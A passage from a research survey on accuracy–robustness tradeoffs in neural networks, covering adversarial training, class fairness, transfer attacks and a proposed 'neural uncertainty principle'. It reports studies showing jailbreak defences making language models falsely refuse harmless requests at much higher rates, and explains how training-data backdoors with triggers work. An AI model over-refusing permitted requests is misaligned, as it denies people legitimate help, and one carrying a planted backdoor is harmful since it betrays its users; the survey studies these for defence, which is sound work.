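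Their method uses ordinary adversarial training up to a perturbation size of 12/255, then alternates between two kinds of training step. In the first, a strong attack produces images that may look like another class. The training target mixes the network's prediction for the original image with its prediction for an even more altered version, which allows the prediction to change partly. In the second, the attack must also keep the image perceptually similar to the original, and the target is the network's prediction for the original alone.

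With a wide network, this gave 85.3% clean accuracy, about the same as the best competing method in the comparison. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 58.0%, compared with 56.2%. At 16/255, under attacks that rarely change what people see, it was 35.3%, compared with 30.9%. Robustness to ℓ1 changes also improved, from 37.3% to 45.7%. However, the method uses no human judgments and relies on the assumption that the network's own predictions show when a picture's meaning has changed.

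Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, used human labels instead. Ten people labelled 500 MNIST digits altered by Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm. The researchers trained networks on these and tested them on 100 handmade examples:

| Training | Clean | Sensitivity-based examples | Invariance-based examples |
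|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Against sensitivity-based examples | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Against one kind, then the other | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Against both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training against both at once recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on invariance-based examples but lowered accuracy on the other kind by 10 points. Accuracy fluctuated during training, and at one point this network reached 87% and 76%, close to the best figure in each column. The remaining conflict may therefore be small, though the researchers chose that point after seeing the results. Human labels were essential. With the algorithm's labels instead, training on one kind and then the other gave only 17.4% and 28.0%.

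Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, report a smaller gain on invariance-based MNIST examples, from 85.7% to 87.8%. They tested sensitivity only with a weak one-step attack. Their loss, as written, pulls an altered digit towards the original, which should encourage the network to ignore the change.

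### When the true label is known exactly

Human labels are expensive, but in artificial data researchers can calculate the right answer after any change. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) did this for graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. Nodes of the same class were about four times as likely to share an edge as nodes of different classes. The network had to classify a new node from its features and edges, and an attacker could add or remove edges.

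In one setting, adding three edges to the graph was enough to change the most probable class, and so the right answer, for 47% of nodes. All the graph networks kept their original answers past the point where the right answer changed. For one network, 30.3% of its measured robustness was to changes that had already altered the right answer, although the figure was 11.4% under a stronger attack. Letting that network also use the known labels of other nodes reduced the share from 30.3% to 20.9%. This did not lower test accuracy, and it often made the network more robust to changes that kept the right answer, so the two kinds of error can fall together.

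Gosch and colleagues also proved that the tradeoff with accuracy disappears if robustness is defined as following the true label. They added a penalty for both kinds of error to the ordinary error rate. The best possible classifier has the lowest ordinary error, and it has no penalty because its answers are the standard for what is right. Any classifier that minimises the sum must therefore also have the lowest ordinary error.

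This result follows almost directly from the definition. To apply it, a trainer has to know the right answer for every altered input, and for photographs that means asking people.

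## Losses in other classes, against other attacks and in language models, since 2020

Robust accuracy is an average over a test set, and it covers only attacks on a trained network's inputs. Adversarial training could raise this average while making the network worse on some classes or more vulnerable to a different kind of attack. Since 2020, researchers have tested for both effects and have found similar side effects in language models.

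### Easy and hard classes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of pictures in every class. The ℓ∞ radius was 8/255. These are the accuracies for the two classes that the ordinary network found hardest and the two it found easiest:

| Class | Clean, ordinary | Clean, hardened | Robust, ordinary | Robust, hardened |
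|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 0% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 0% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 0% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 0% | 65.7% |

Cats lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robust accuracy. The gap in clean accuracy between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points. But every class became more robust, so these figures are not evidence that robustness moved from one class to another.

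Xu and colleagues explained the gap using two normally distributed classes whose centres are equally far from zero. One class is compact, and the other is more spread out and so harder to classify. They proved that, on clean inputs, the most robust linear classifier makes fewer errors than the most accurate one on the compact class and more errors on the wide class.

For example, suppose there is one feature, with centres at −2 and 2, standard deviations of 1 and 2, and an attack radius of 1. The attacker can move the centres to −1 and 1. The best boundary then shifts from −0.34 to 0.24, towards the wide class:

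| Boundary | Compact class, clean | Wide class, clean | Compact class, attacked | Wide class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate (−0.34) | 95.2% | 87.9% | 74.5% | 74.9% |
| Most robust (0.24) | 98.7% | 81.1% | 89.2% | 64.8% |

This is a waterbed effect, because the wide class becomes less robust even as average robust accuracy rises. The two classes share a boundary, so moving it to help one always hurts the other. Under attack, the compact class gains 14.7 points and the wide class loses 10.1, so the total is not fixed.

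The conflict in this example comes from the overlap between classes. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes do not overlap at the usual radius, so a flexible network may be able to avoid the same conflict there. A trained network can still confuse classes that look alike. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) attributes the gap between classes at least partly to features that some classes share.

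To narrow the gap, Xu and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network and kept training it while monitoring each class's errors. Their reweighting method gives a class more weight in the loss if its clean or boundary error is too far above average. A second method, remargin, enlarges the attack radius for classes with a high boundary error, up to 16/255. They also combined the two:

| Dataset and training | Average clean | Worst class, clean | Average robust | Worst class, robust |
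|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-10, reweighting | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10, both methods | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |
| SVHN, standard adversarial | 90.6% | 80.2% | 53.6% | 26.3% |
| SVHN, both methods | 92.3% | 87.2% | 56.1% | 36.0% |

(The paper's figures for the worst class on CIFAR-10 differ by a point between its two comparisons.)

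On CIFAR-10, the combination raised the worst class's clean accuracy by at least 7 points and lowered the average by 1.5, so the other nine classes must have lost at least 2.4 points on average. On SVHN, all four measures improved, which would be impossible if one class could gain only at the others' expense. The additional training may account for part of the improvement, and the robust accuracies come from a gradient attack, not AutoAttack.

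The result also depends on the method. When Xu and colleagues gave extra weight to the boundary error for deer, that error fell but the clean error for deer rose. Enlarging the attack radius for deer reduced the boundary error without raising the clean error. The only remedy tested in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* was reweighting, which lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *GF-Score* (2026) lists many later remedies, including one that adapts the strength of the training attack to each class.

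### Backdoors planted in training data

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network by tampering with its training data. The network behaves normally until an input contains a particular mark, called the trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same tampered data, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Backdoor success is the share of pictures with the trigger that a network wrongly assigns to the attacker's chosen class:

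| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Here, training made networks more robust to one attack but more vulnerable to another than an ordinary network. This happened not only with training on gradient attacks but also with certified training by interval bound propagation, where the success rate of backdoor attacks on MNIST rose from 36.3% to 92.4%.

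Weng and colleagues suggested that adversarial training makes a network ignore faint patterns and rely on features that are hard to alter. In their explanation, a trigger is such a feature, and the tampered data link it closely to one class. Their evidence is mainly a set of images showing which pixels most affected the networks' predictions. The explanation is probably incomplete, because adversarial training also strengthened backdoors whose triggers were not features of this kind.

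One of their results suggests the loss is at least partly avoidable. On MNIST, adding layers that remove noise from the network's internal values reduced backdoor success after adversarial training from 67.2% to 20.8%, while robust accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 90.6%. The same layers did not help on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

Later work found that the effect can reverse. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied the threat model and training radius in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. For triggers confined to a small patch of a CIFAR-10 picture, ℓ∞ training made the backdoor more effective up to a radius of about 12/255. At 16/255 the backdoor almost stopped working, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Training against small spatial distortions, which move pixels instead of changing their values, cut backdoor success from 100% to 3.0%, with 84.2% clean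 accuracy.

The results were reversed for a trigger spread faintly over the whole picture. ℓ∞ training at a radius of 4/255 reduced backdoor success from 98.5% to 4.6%, but training on spatial distortions left it at about 80%. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of training. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, average success fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and average clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%.

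So adversarial training does not have to strengthen backdoors. But the combined method used an ℓ∞ radius of only 2/255, and Gao and colleagues reported only clean accuracy and backdoor success, not robust accuracy. Their results don't show that one network can resist both backdoors and adversarial examples at the usual radius of 8/255.

Some networks have weaknesses that act like backdoors even though nobody planted them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for these in ImageNet networks with ℓ2 adversarial training. Attacks exploiting one kind succeeded 20% of the time on a network trained at a radius of 1 and 60% of the time on one trained at a radius of 3. Adversarial training helped somewhat overall, but training against stronger attacks did not always help more.

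In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) defined memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a type of classifier can label arbitrarily while still classifying real data correctly. Suppose all real data have zeros in the last 10 of 100 features. A linear classifier can then give those 10 features any weights without changing its answers on real data, so an attacker can use them for a backdoor. Manoj and Blum proved that, in their setting, a backdoor is possible if and only if this capacity is at least 1 for the triggers the attacker may use.

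Spare capacity does not make the tradeoff necessary, because the theory does not imply that resisting adversarial examples must increase it. Manoj and Blum proved that adversarial training can defend against backdoors if the threat model includes every possible trigger and no trigger changes the true label. Under those conditions, a learner with enough data can either find a classifier that resists the backdoor or detect the tampering. It can detect tampering because the tampered examples contradict the clean ones, which keeps the adversarial loss high.

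The theorem also assumes that the learner can minimise the adversarial loss exactly. Weng and colleagues' triggers were visible marks, probably well outside the ℓ∞ ball used in training, so their results do not contradict the theorem. The loss of robustness they found looks like a side effect of training against a threat model that excludes the trigger.

Adversarial training may make backdoors easier to remove. Weng and colleagues tested a defence that reconstructs likely triggers from a trained network and then retrains the network to ignore them. After this defence, a complex trigger on CIFAR-10 still worked 39.3% of the time on an ordinary network and 1.2% of the time on an adversarially trained one. But the two networks were trained on different kinds of tampered data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

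### Attacks that carry over between networks

Adversarial examples made on one network often fool others, which matters when an attacker cannot see the target's weights. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, built ordinary and hardened versions of 36 ImageNet network designs. In their main test, they made adversarial examples on eight of the smaller networks and measured the accuracy of sixteen larger ones on them, at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255:

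| Examples made on | Accuracy of hardened targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened networks | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Whether hardening a network helps therefore depends on which other networks an attacker can use. If only ordinary networks are available, hardening the target raises its accuracy under attack from 32.9% to 48.1%. If hardened networks are available, hardening the target lowers its accuracy from 26.6% to 13.2%. Releasing a hardened network can also lower the accuracy of other people's ordinary networks from 32.9% to 26.6%.

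These figures probably overstate the effect. Hardened ImageNet networks usually have lower clean accuracy, which explains part of the 13.2%. The radius is also four times the usual one for ImageNet. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that changes this large can damage the picture itself, so they may fool many networks that share no specific weakness.

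The main test used a radius of 4/255 and counted only pictures that every system in a comparison had classified correctly before the attack. Attacks still carried over between adversarially trained networks. The effect was severe for purification defences, which clean a picture before the classifier receives it. Adversarial examples made on one purification system fooled others 80.4% of the time on average. But attacks could carry over poorly between an ordinary and a hardened network of the same design, so similar training can matter more than similar design.

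Both papers suggest that hardened networks become alike because they rely on similar robust features. If only a few features of a picture are both informative and hard to alter, every hardened network would have to use them, and some shared weakness would be unavoidable. Neither paper tests whether there are only a few. If there are many, developers could train networks to rely on different ones, and Wang and colleagues recommend aiming for this kind of diversity.

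### Side effects of defences in language models

Developers also train language models to resist particular risks, though these models have no direct equivalent of an ℓp ball around a picture. In *From Defender to Devil*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) introduced CrossRiskEval, a framework that measures how a defence against one risk affects others. They compared 14 defended language models, covering 12 defences, with the models they were based on. The defences target safety (harmful content), fairness (social bias) or privacy (revealing personal information). The framework has three measures for each risk.

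Each defended model has six measures for the two risks that its defence does not target. Counting the published results gives:

| Target of the defence | Models | Other risk rose | Other risk fell | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 5 | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| Fairness | 4 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Privacy | 5 | 16 | 3 | 11 |

Some of the increases were large. After two versions of Llama 2 were edited to reduce gender stereotypes, they complied with 72% and 62% more harmful requests and disclosed private email addresses 21% and 18% more often. After a safety defence was applied to one version of Mistral, it disclosed addresses 52% more often. These are relative changes, so a rise from 5% to 10% counts as a 100% increase.

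Other defences helped with risks besides the ones they targeted. A version of Llama 2 trained to avoid toxic language made 26% fewer errors in recognising stereotypes and agreed with them slightly less often. Beaver-7B, a model with safety training, complied with 83% fewer direct requests for private information but disclosed 3% more email addresses. Of two privacy defences on the same base model, one reduced errors in recognising stereotypes by 47% and the other increased them by 45%.

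The method has several weaknesses. Meng and colleagues compared each defended model only with its base model, so some of the changes might have come from further training of any kind rather than from the defense. Their significance test compared five runs of each model and counted changes as small as 0.5% as significant. Four of the increases are exactly 100.0%, so the researchers may have capped the figures.

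Meng and colleagues looked for a shared cause by identifying the neurons that most affected each risk. Some neurons raised one risk and lowered another. In one version of Mistral, about 458 neurons mattered most for fairness, and 26 of these had opposite effects on fairness and privacy. After most defences, the activity of such neurons changed in the direction that matched the change in risk.

These neurons are a plausible shared resource, but they do not make the losses unavoidable. They always made up less than 10% of the neurons linked to a risk, and further training might separate their functions. Meng and colleagues propose training that leaves these neurons unchanged, but did not test it.

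Tests like these can find only the side effects that researchers think to measure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated audit that compares a model's free-form answers before and after a modification. The audit found unexpected changes in behaviour.

### Safety defences and usefulness

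Safety defences can also make a language model less useful. Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, tested seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They measured the accuracy of seven models on 570 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and how often the models refused 500 requests that sounded harmful but were harmless or merely controversial. These are some of the results:

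| Model and defence | Accuracy before and after | False refusals before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, ICD (added text) | 31%, 3% | 46%, 91% |
| GPT-3.5, PAT (added text) | 65%, 46% | 8%, 39% |
| GPT-4, PAT (added text) | 77%, 80% | 9%, 6% |
| Llama 3, CST (further training) | 66%, 62% | 19%, 95% |
| Vicuna, SafeUnlearn (further training) | 48%, 49% | 11%, 40% |
| Mistral 0.2, SafeUnlearn (further training) | 18%, 50% | 7%, 42% |

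The same defence, PAT, made GPT-3.5 worse on both measures and GPT-4 slightly better on both. Mistral's accuracy rose because the defence made it better at giving answers in the required format, so the gain isn't evidence of more knowledge.

Some of these losses came with almost no benefit. PAT reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 by only 0.2 points. The defence on Llama 3 slightly increased the jailbreaks' success rate, which had averaged below 5%. Llama 2's refusals under ICD came from a flaw in the defence. ICD adds an example of a harmful request and a refusal to each prompt, and the model was refusing this example instead of the user's request.

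If a model refuses every request whose estimated harm is above a threshold, and its estimates for harmful and harmless requests overlap, then changing the threshold trades safety against usefulness. With a lower threshold, the model refuses more of both kinds of request, much as moving the boundary in Xu and colleagues' example helps one class and hurts the other. Better estimates would reduce both kinds of error. Worse estimates can increase both, which may explain what happened with the four fairness defences that Meng and colleagues tested. All four models complied with more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones, and a change in the threshold alone cannot cause both.

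## The search for a conserved quantity, since 2022

The only strictly conserved total so far is the sum of two accuracies in Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, which applies to two fixed changes on an artificial dataset. Since 2022, a Chinese group around the physicist Jun-Jie Zhang and the mathematician Deyu Meng has argued for a law that would apply to every neural network, modelled on the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics. (TRADES is the work of a different Zhang.)

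### From wave functions to loss functions

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle states that a particle's position and momentum cannot both be sharply defined. If Δx and Δp are their standard deviations, then Δx·Δp is at least ½ in suitable units. The same mathematics applies to any smooth curve that falls to zero at both ends, where the inequality quantifies how a narrow bump must have steep sides.

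Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks*, applied the inequality to a classifier's loss. They fixed a label, such as "car", and treated the loss for that label as a function of the input. They rescaled this function so that its square integrates to 1 and can serve as a probability density, which is highest where the loss is large. For each input value, Δx is the spread of that value under this density, and Δp measures how fast the rescaled loss changes with it. In their interpretation, an accurate network needs a small Δx to keep the classes apart, so it must have a large Δp, which helps attackers who follow the gradient.

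(The paper leaves out a factor of −i that quantum mechanics includes. Taken literally, its definition makes the square of Δp negative. The inequality is correct once the factor is restored, as in the group's 2026 version.)

As evidence, they tracked networks during ordinary training, using a four-step attack. These are some of the results after one pass through the data and after 50:

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
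|---|---|---|
| YGCNN, MNIST | 97.4%, then 99.2% | 59.8%, then 45.7% |
| ConvNet, MNIST | 97.3%, then 98.7% | 41.4%, then 53.7% |
| ResNet, MNIST | 98.7%, then 99.6% | 90.9%, then 98.3% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 70.4%, then 86.9% | 10.7%, then 1.5% |

Two of these networks became more accurate and more robust at the same time. Zhang and colleagues explained that such networks had not yet reached the lower bound, while YGCNN approximately had. But they reported no value of Δx or Δp for any of the networks, so this explanation would fit any result.

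Zhang and Meng (2024), in *Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Neural Network Vulnerabilities*, estimated Δx and Δp by Monte Carlo integration, which averages over randomly chosen points. They used three small networks, one for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. During training, Δx tended to fall and Δp to rise, while clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. The pattern was clearer for a network's internal features than for pixels. This is evidence that Δx and Δp move in opposite directions, but not that a bound forces them to, because the main text does not compare their product with ½. Zhang and Meng also called their estimates approximate, since integrals over so many dimensions take very long to compute.

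In *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added an example whose inputs have only two coordinates. Points are spread evenly over a plane, and each point's label depends on which side of a line it falls. Over 500 training passes, the loss became steeper at the line, Δx fell and Δp rose. Clean accuracy increased and robust accuracy decreased.

In this example, however, a boundary exactly on the line gives perfect clean accuracy and, for attacks small compared with the square, the highest possible robust accuracy. How steeply the loss rises at that boundary affects neither accuracy. There is therefore no inherent tradeoff between the two on this data, and the decline in robust accuracy must have come from training or from the way the attack worked.

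The same paper concludes that the principle applies more strongly to features than to pixels, because robust accuracy fell further during training when the attack changed the output of a network's early layers than when it changed the pixels. But the inequality applies equally to both, so it cannot explain the difference.

### Deriving the Neural Uncertainty Principle

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's most developed version, which allows for correlation between an input's position and the slope of the loss there. Let L(x) be the loss at input x for a given label, and let x_u be the input's coordinate along some direction u. The derivation has five steps.

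It begins by building a state from the loss, a function with complex values:

$$\psi(x)=\frac{|L(x)|}{\sqrt{\beta}}\,e^{iL(x)},\qquad \beta=\int L(x)^2\,dx$$

The squared size of ψ is L²/β, so inputs with a high loss get the most weight. Many of these lie near the decision boundary. The factor e^{iL} has size 1, so it does not affect this weighting, but differentiating it produces the slope of L.

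Next come two operators, rules that turn one function into another. The position operator multiplies a function by x_u, and the derivative operator differentiates it along u and multiplies by −i:

$$\hat{x}\psi=x_u\,\psi,\qquad \hat{p}\,\psi=-i\,\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial x_u}$$

The order in which x̂ and p̂ are applied to a function g matters. By the product rule, x̂p̂g − p̂x̂g = ig, where x̂p̂g means applying p̂ first.

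Each operator's spread in the state ψ, Δx or Δp, is the length of the vector obtained by subtracting the operator's average from it and applying the result to ψ. The two operators also have a covariance C, which Zhang and colleagues proved equals the ordinary covariance between x_u and the slope ∂L/∂x_u, with inputs weighted by L².

The fourth step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two vectors' lengths is at least the size of their inner product. The inner product here is a complex number. Its real part is C, and its imaginary part has size ½ because of the order effect. This gives the Robertson–Schrödinger inequality:

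$$\Delta x^2\,\Delta p^2 \;\ge\; C^2+\tfrac14$$

Finally, the mixed operator m̂ = x̂ + λp̂ absorbs the covariance. Its variance is Δx² + 2λC + λ²Δp², which is smallest when λ = −C/Δp². Calling the smallest value Δm² gives

$$\Delta m^2\,\Delta p^2=\Delta x^2\,\Delta p^2-C^2\;\ge\;\tfrac14,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta m\cdot\Delta p\ge\tfrac12$$

Zhang and colleagues interpret Δm as the thickness of the ambiguous zone around the decision boundary and associate a small value with high clean accuracy. A large Δp means that small changes can greatly alter the loss. If the product of Δm and Δp is close to ½, thinning the ambiguous zone must increase sensitivity.

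Suppose, for example, that the loss along one direction is a bell curve, h·exp(−x²/4w²), with height h and width w:

| Loss curve | Δm | Δp | Δm·Δp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height 1, width 1 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Height 1, width ½ | 0.44 | 1.16 | 0.51 |
| Height 10, width 1 | 0.43 | 3.01 | 1.30 |

Halving the width halves Δm and doubles Δp, as the principle suggests. But multiplying the loss by 10 also halves Δm, even though this only changes the loss's unit. The classifier's answers and its vulnerability stay the same.

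### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality holds for any function that meets its conditions, including the loss of an untrained network, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between good and bad classifiers. It is also a lower bound, not a conservation law, since the product can take any value above ½.

Even at the limit, it may not constrain the gradient that attackers use. Zhang and colleagues show that

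$$\Delta p^2=\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_u}\right)+\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{\partial \ln|L|}{\partial x_u}\right)$$

The first term is the spread of the loss gradient, and the second is the spread of the gradient divided by the loss. By Heisenberg's original inequality, the second term alone is large enough to satisfy the bound. Shrinking the loss by a constant factor can therefore make the first term arbitrarily small without violating the bound.

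The value ½ also depends on the loss falling to zero at the edges of the input range, which are 0 and 1 for colour values. A real network's loss does not fall to zero there. A classifier that always gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10 at every input. Its Δm is 0.29 and its Δp is zero, so the product is zero. The paper's supplement allows for a constant other than ½ on a bounded range, and in this case the constant has to be zero.

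The theorem's integrals also cover every possible input, and nearly all of these look like random noise. The experiments average only over pictures, and the theorem does not hold for such averages. If pictures of different classes are well separated, a classifier can label every picture in a dataset correctly and be flat around each one. The gradient is then zero at every picture, so its spread over the dataset is also zero. The steep parts that the theorem requires can lie among inputs that the network will never be given.

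### Robustness without adversarial training

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a quicker measure in place of Δm and Δp, the absolute cosine of the angle between a picture and its loss gradient, both treated as lists of numbers. It is high when the two point in similar or opposite directions. During ordinary training, the cosine fell towards zero for pictures the network classified correctly and stayed higher for those it got wrong. Shifting pictures a small step along the gradient usually raised the cosine and lowered accuracy.

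These findings do not test the bound, though they may help identify difficult pictures. Zhang and colleagues define a slack ratio, the product divided by its minimum, but do not report it for any network. They state that the cosine is a proxy and does not estimate the slack. They add in the supplement that the product can be at its minimum whether or not position and slope are correlated, so a high cosine does not mean that a network is near the limit.

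They also tried to make networks robust by reducing this correlation. Their method, ConjMask, starts from an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. In each training step, it selects pictures that the network gets wrong or classifies with very low confidence. It blends random values into the pixels where the product of colour value and gradient is largest, then trains the network on the result. A second version also penalises widely spread class scores (LogitReg) and adds a term that compares the network's output with its output on a uniform grey picture.

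The results for a ResNet-18 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 were:

| Training | Clean | 20-step attack | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, loss immune to rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TRADES | 74.6% | 44.1% | 43.9% | 42.3% |
| ConjMask | 85.3% | 77.6% | 77.0% | 1.3% |
| ConjMask with LogitReg | 87.6% | 62.7% | 36.9% | 43.3% |

Auto-PGD is a gradient attack in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. A method's robust accuracy can be no higher than the lowest figure in its row, so ConjMask alone gives at most 1.3%. The drop from 77.0% to 1.3% after a change of loss is a typical sign of gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute it to separate "channels" of vulnerability, and point out that the trained network has no mechanism for hiding its gradients. But training can produce masking without such a mechanism, as Tramèr and Boneh found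 on MNIST.

With LogitReg, robust accuracy is at most 36.9%, and clean accuracy falls by 3.9 points. The true robust accuracy could be much lower. The published results omit Square Attack, which needs no gradients, although the protocol includes it. On EfficientNet-B0, a different design, the lowest robust accuracy was 21.9%, with clean accuracy of 81.2%. On a small vision transformer, the two figures were 14.6% and 71.2%.

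The comparison with TRADES makes the new method look better than it is. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 in Croce and Hein's experiments had 84.0% clean and 48.1% robust accuracy, well above the TRADES network in this comparison on both measures. Zhang and colleagues do describe their methods as tests of a mechanism, not competitive defences.

The results also don't suggest that these networks were close to a limit. Adding LogitReg to the ResNet-18 raised clean accuracy by 2.4 points and the lowest robust accuracy from 1.3% to 36.9%. An extra experiment penalized a similar correlation, between a network's class scores and a processed version of its gradient. This raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a one-step attack from 6.8% to 29.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 88.4%. A one-step attack is too weak to establish how much robustness the network gained.

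The paper extends the principle to language models, where it predicts the opposite problem. A low cosine between a prompt and its gradient is supposed to mean that the prompt constrains the answer too little, so the model hallucinates. On mathematics problems, a model's false answers had lower cosines than its correct ones 69% of the time. A simpler measure, the gap between the model's two highest scores for each next word, did almost as well at 68.5%.

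Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest a waterbed effect between the two faults. Training that makes prompts determine answers more tightly could reduce invention but make models fragile to small changes in wording. They did not test this, and they say such models are far above the minimum product, so the inequality allows Δm to fall without any rise in Δp.

### Extra pixels and steep losses

Bai, Wang and colleagues, including Jun-Jie Zhang, looked for the tradeoff more directly in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026). They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures by inserting rows and columns of constant-value pixels, which carry no information about the class. In the main experiment, each picture grew from 32 × 32 to 160 × 160 pixels, so only one pixel in 25 came from the original.

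A ResNet-18 trained on the enlarged pictures reached 95.6% clean accuracy, compared with 90.5% on the originals. Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to symmetry breaking, in which the constant pixels help training settle on one of many equivalent settings of the network's weights. But larger pictures also give the network larger internal maps and more computation, which could explain some of the gain. Bai and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary enlargement.

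They then attacked the network, allowing changes of up to 8/255 to every pixel, including the inserted ones. Robust accuracy was 0.00%. The loss rose steeply as an attack changed the inserted pixels, and resetting them to their original constant after the attack restored accuracy to 86.3% under AutoAttack. Most of the damage had therefore come from the inserted pixels. These never vary in the training data, so training had done nothing to keep the loss flat in those directions.

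This does not establish that higher accuracy reduced robustness, because AutoAttack had already cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.01%. The 86.3% is not a robust accuracy either, because the attacker did not know about the reset and spent most of its effort on changes that the reset would undo. A simple ten-step attack left only 60.0% accuracy after the reset, even though it is much weaker than AutoAttack. An attacker who knew about the reset would change only the original pixels.

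When the enlargement was only twofold, clean accuracy was still 95.1%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.0% even after the reset. With a fourfold enlargement, the figures were 95.8% and 35.6%. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's first layer, which moves across the picture two pixels at a time and so keeps landing on the same positions in the inserted grid. Whatever the cause, networks with nearly the same clean accuracy differed greatly in where they were vulnerable.

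Bai and colleagues write that training for accuracy "inevitably" creates the steep loss, but their own reset is a counterexample. If the reset becomes the network's first layer, the network gives the same answers on all clean pictures, with 95.6% accuracy, and changes to the inserted pixels have no effect. The steepness in those directions is a side effect of training and does not contribute to the finished network's accuracy.

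### A fixed total that need not do harm

A simple identity illustrates how a total can be conserved without limiting robustness. Suppose that a classifier's score is −1 at a picture of a cat and +1 at a picture of a truck, and that its sign decides the answer. Let D be the distance between the pictures and g(t) the slope of the score at distance t along the straight line from cat to truck. Then

$$\int_0^D g(t)\,dt = 2$$

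This is just the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it holds however the network is trained. If D is 4, the slope could be distributed in any of these ways:

| Where the score rises | Slope there | Change along the line that flips "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly along the whole line | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Only between 1.5 and 2.5 from the cat | 2 | 2.0 |
| Only within 0.2 of the cat | 10 | 0.1 |

The slope adds up to 2 in every row, but the last classifier is 20 times easier to fool than the other two. The middle classifier's maximum slope is four times that of the first, but it is just as robust because its steep part is far from both pictures.

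Training can therefore move the slope to where no data lie, as long as there is room. If the score must stay constant within a distance ε of each picture, all of the rise has to fit into the remaining D − 2ε, and the steepest slope is at least

$$\frac{2}{D-2\varepsilon}$$

With D = 4, this is 0.67 for ε = 0.5, 1 for ε = 1 and 10 for ε = 1.9. The gap between classes plays the same role here as available bandwidth did for the X-29.

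The gap seems wide for CIFAR-10. The two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, so the score's slope between them must be at least 9.4. Keeping the score constant within 8/255 of both images raises this minimum only to 13.4. As with Yang and colleagues' separation result, the difficulty is finding gaps that also hold for new images.

Compared with Bode's integral, each candidate for a law of neural networks lacks something:

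| Candidate | Type | What it covers | Where the cost can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bode's integral | Equality | Linear feedback loops, given the plant | Mostly within the available bandwidth |
| Uncertainty relation | Inequality | Any loss that vanishes at the edges of the input range | Inputs that are not pictures |
| Slope identity | Equality | Any smooth score with fixed values at two pictures | The gap between the pictures |
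| Tramèr and Boneh's sum of accuracies | Equality | Two fixed changes on an artificial dataset | Only from one accuracy to the other |

### Networks inside feedback loops

Bode's proof cannot provide the missing conservation law for classifiers. It relies on the sensitivity function S, which exists only when a system's output feeds back into its input, and a feedforward classifier has no such feedback.

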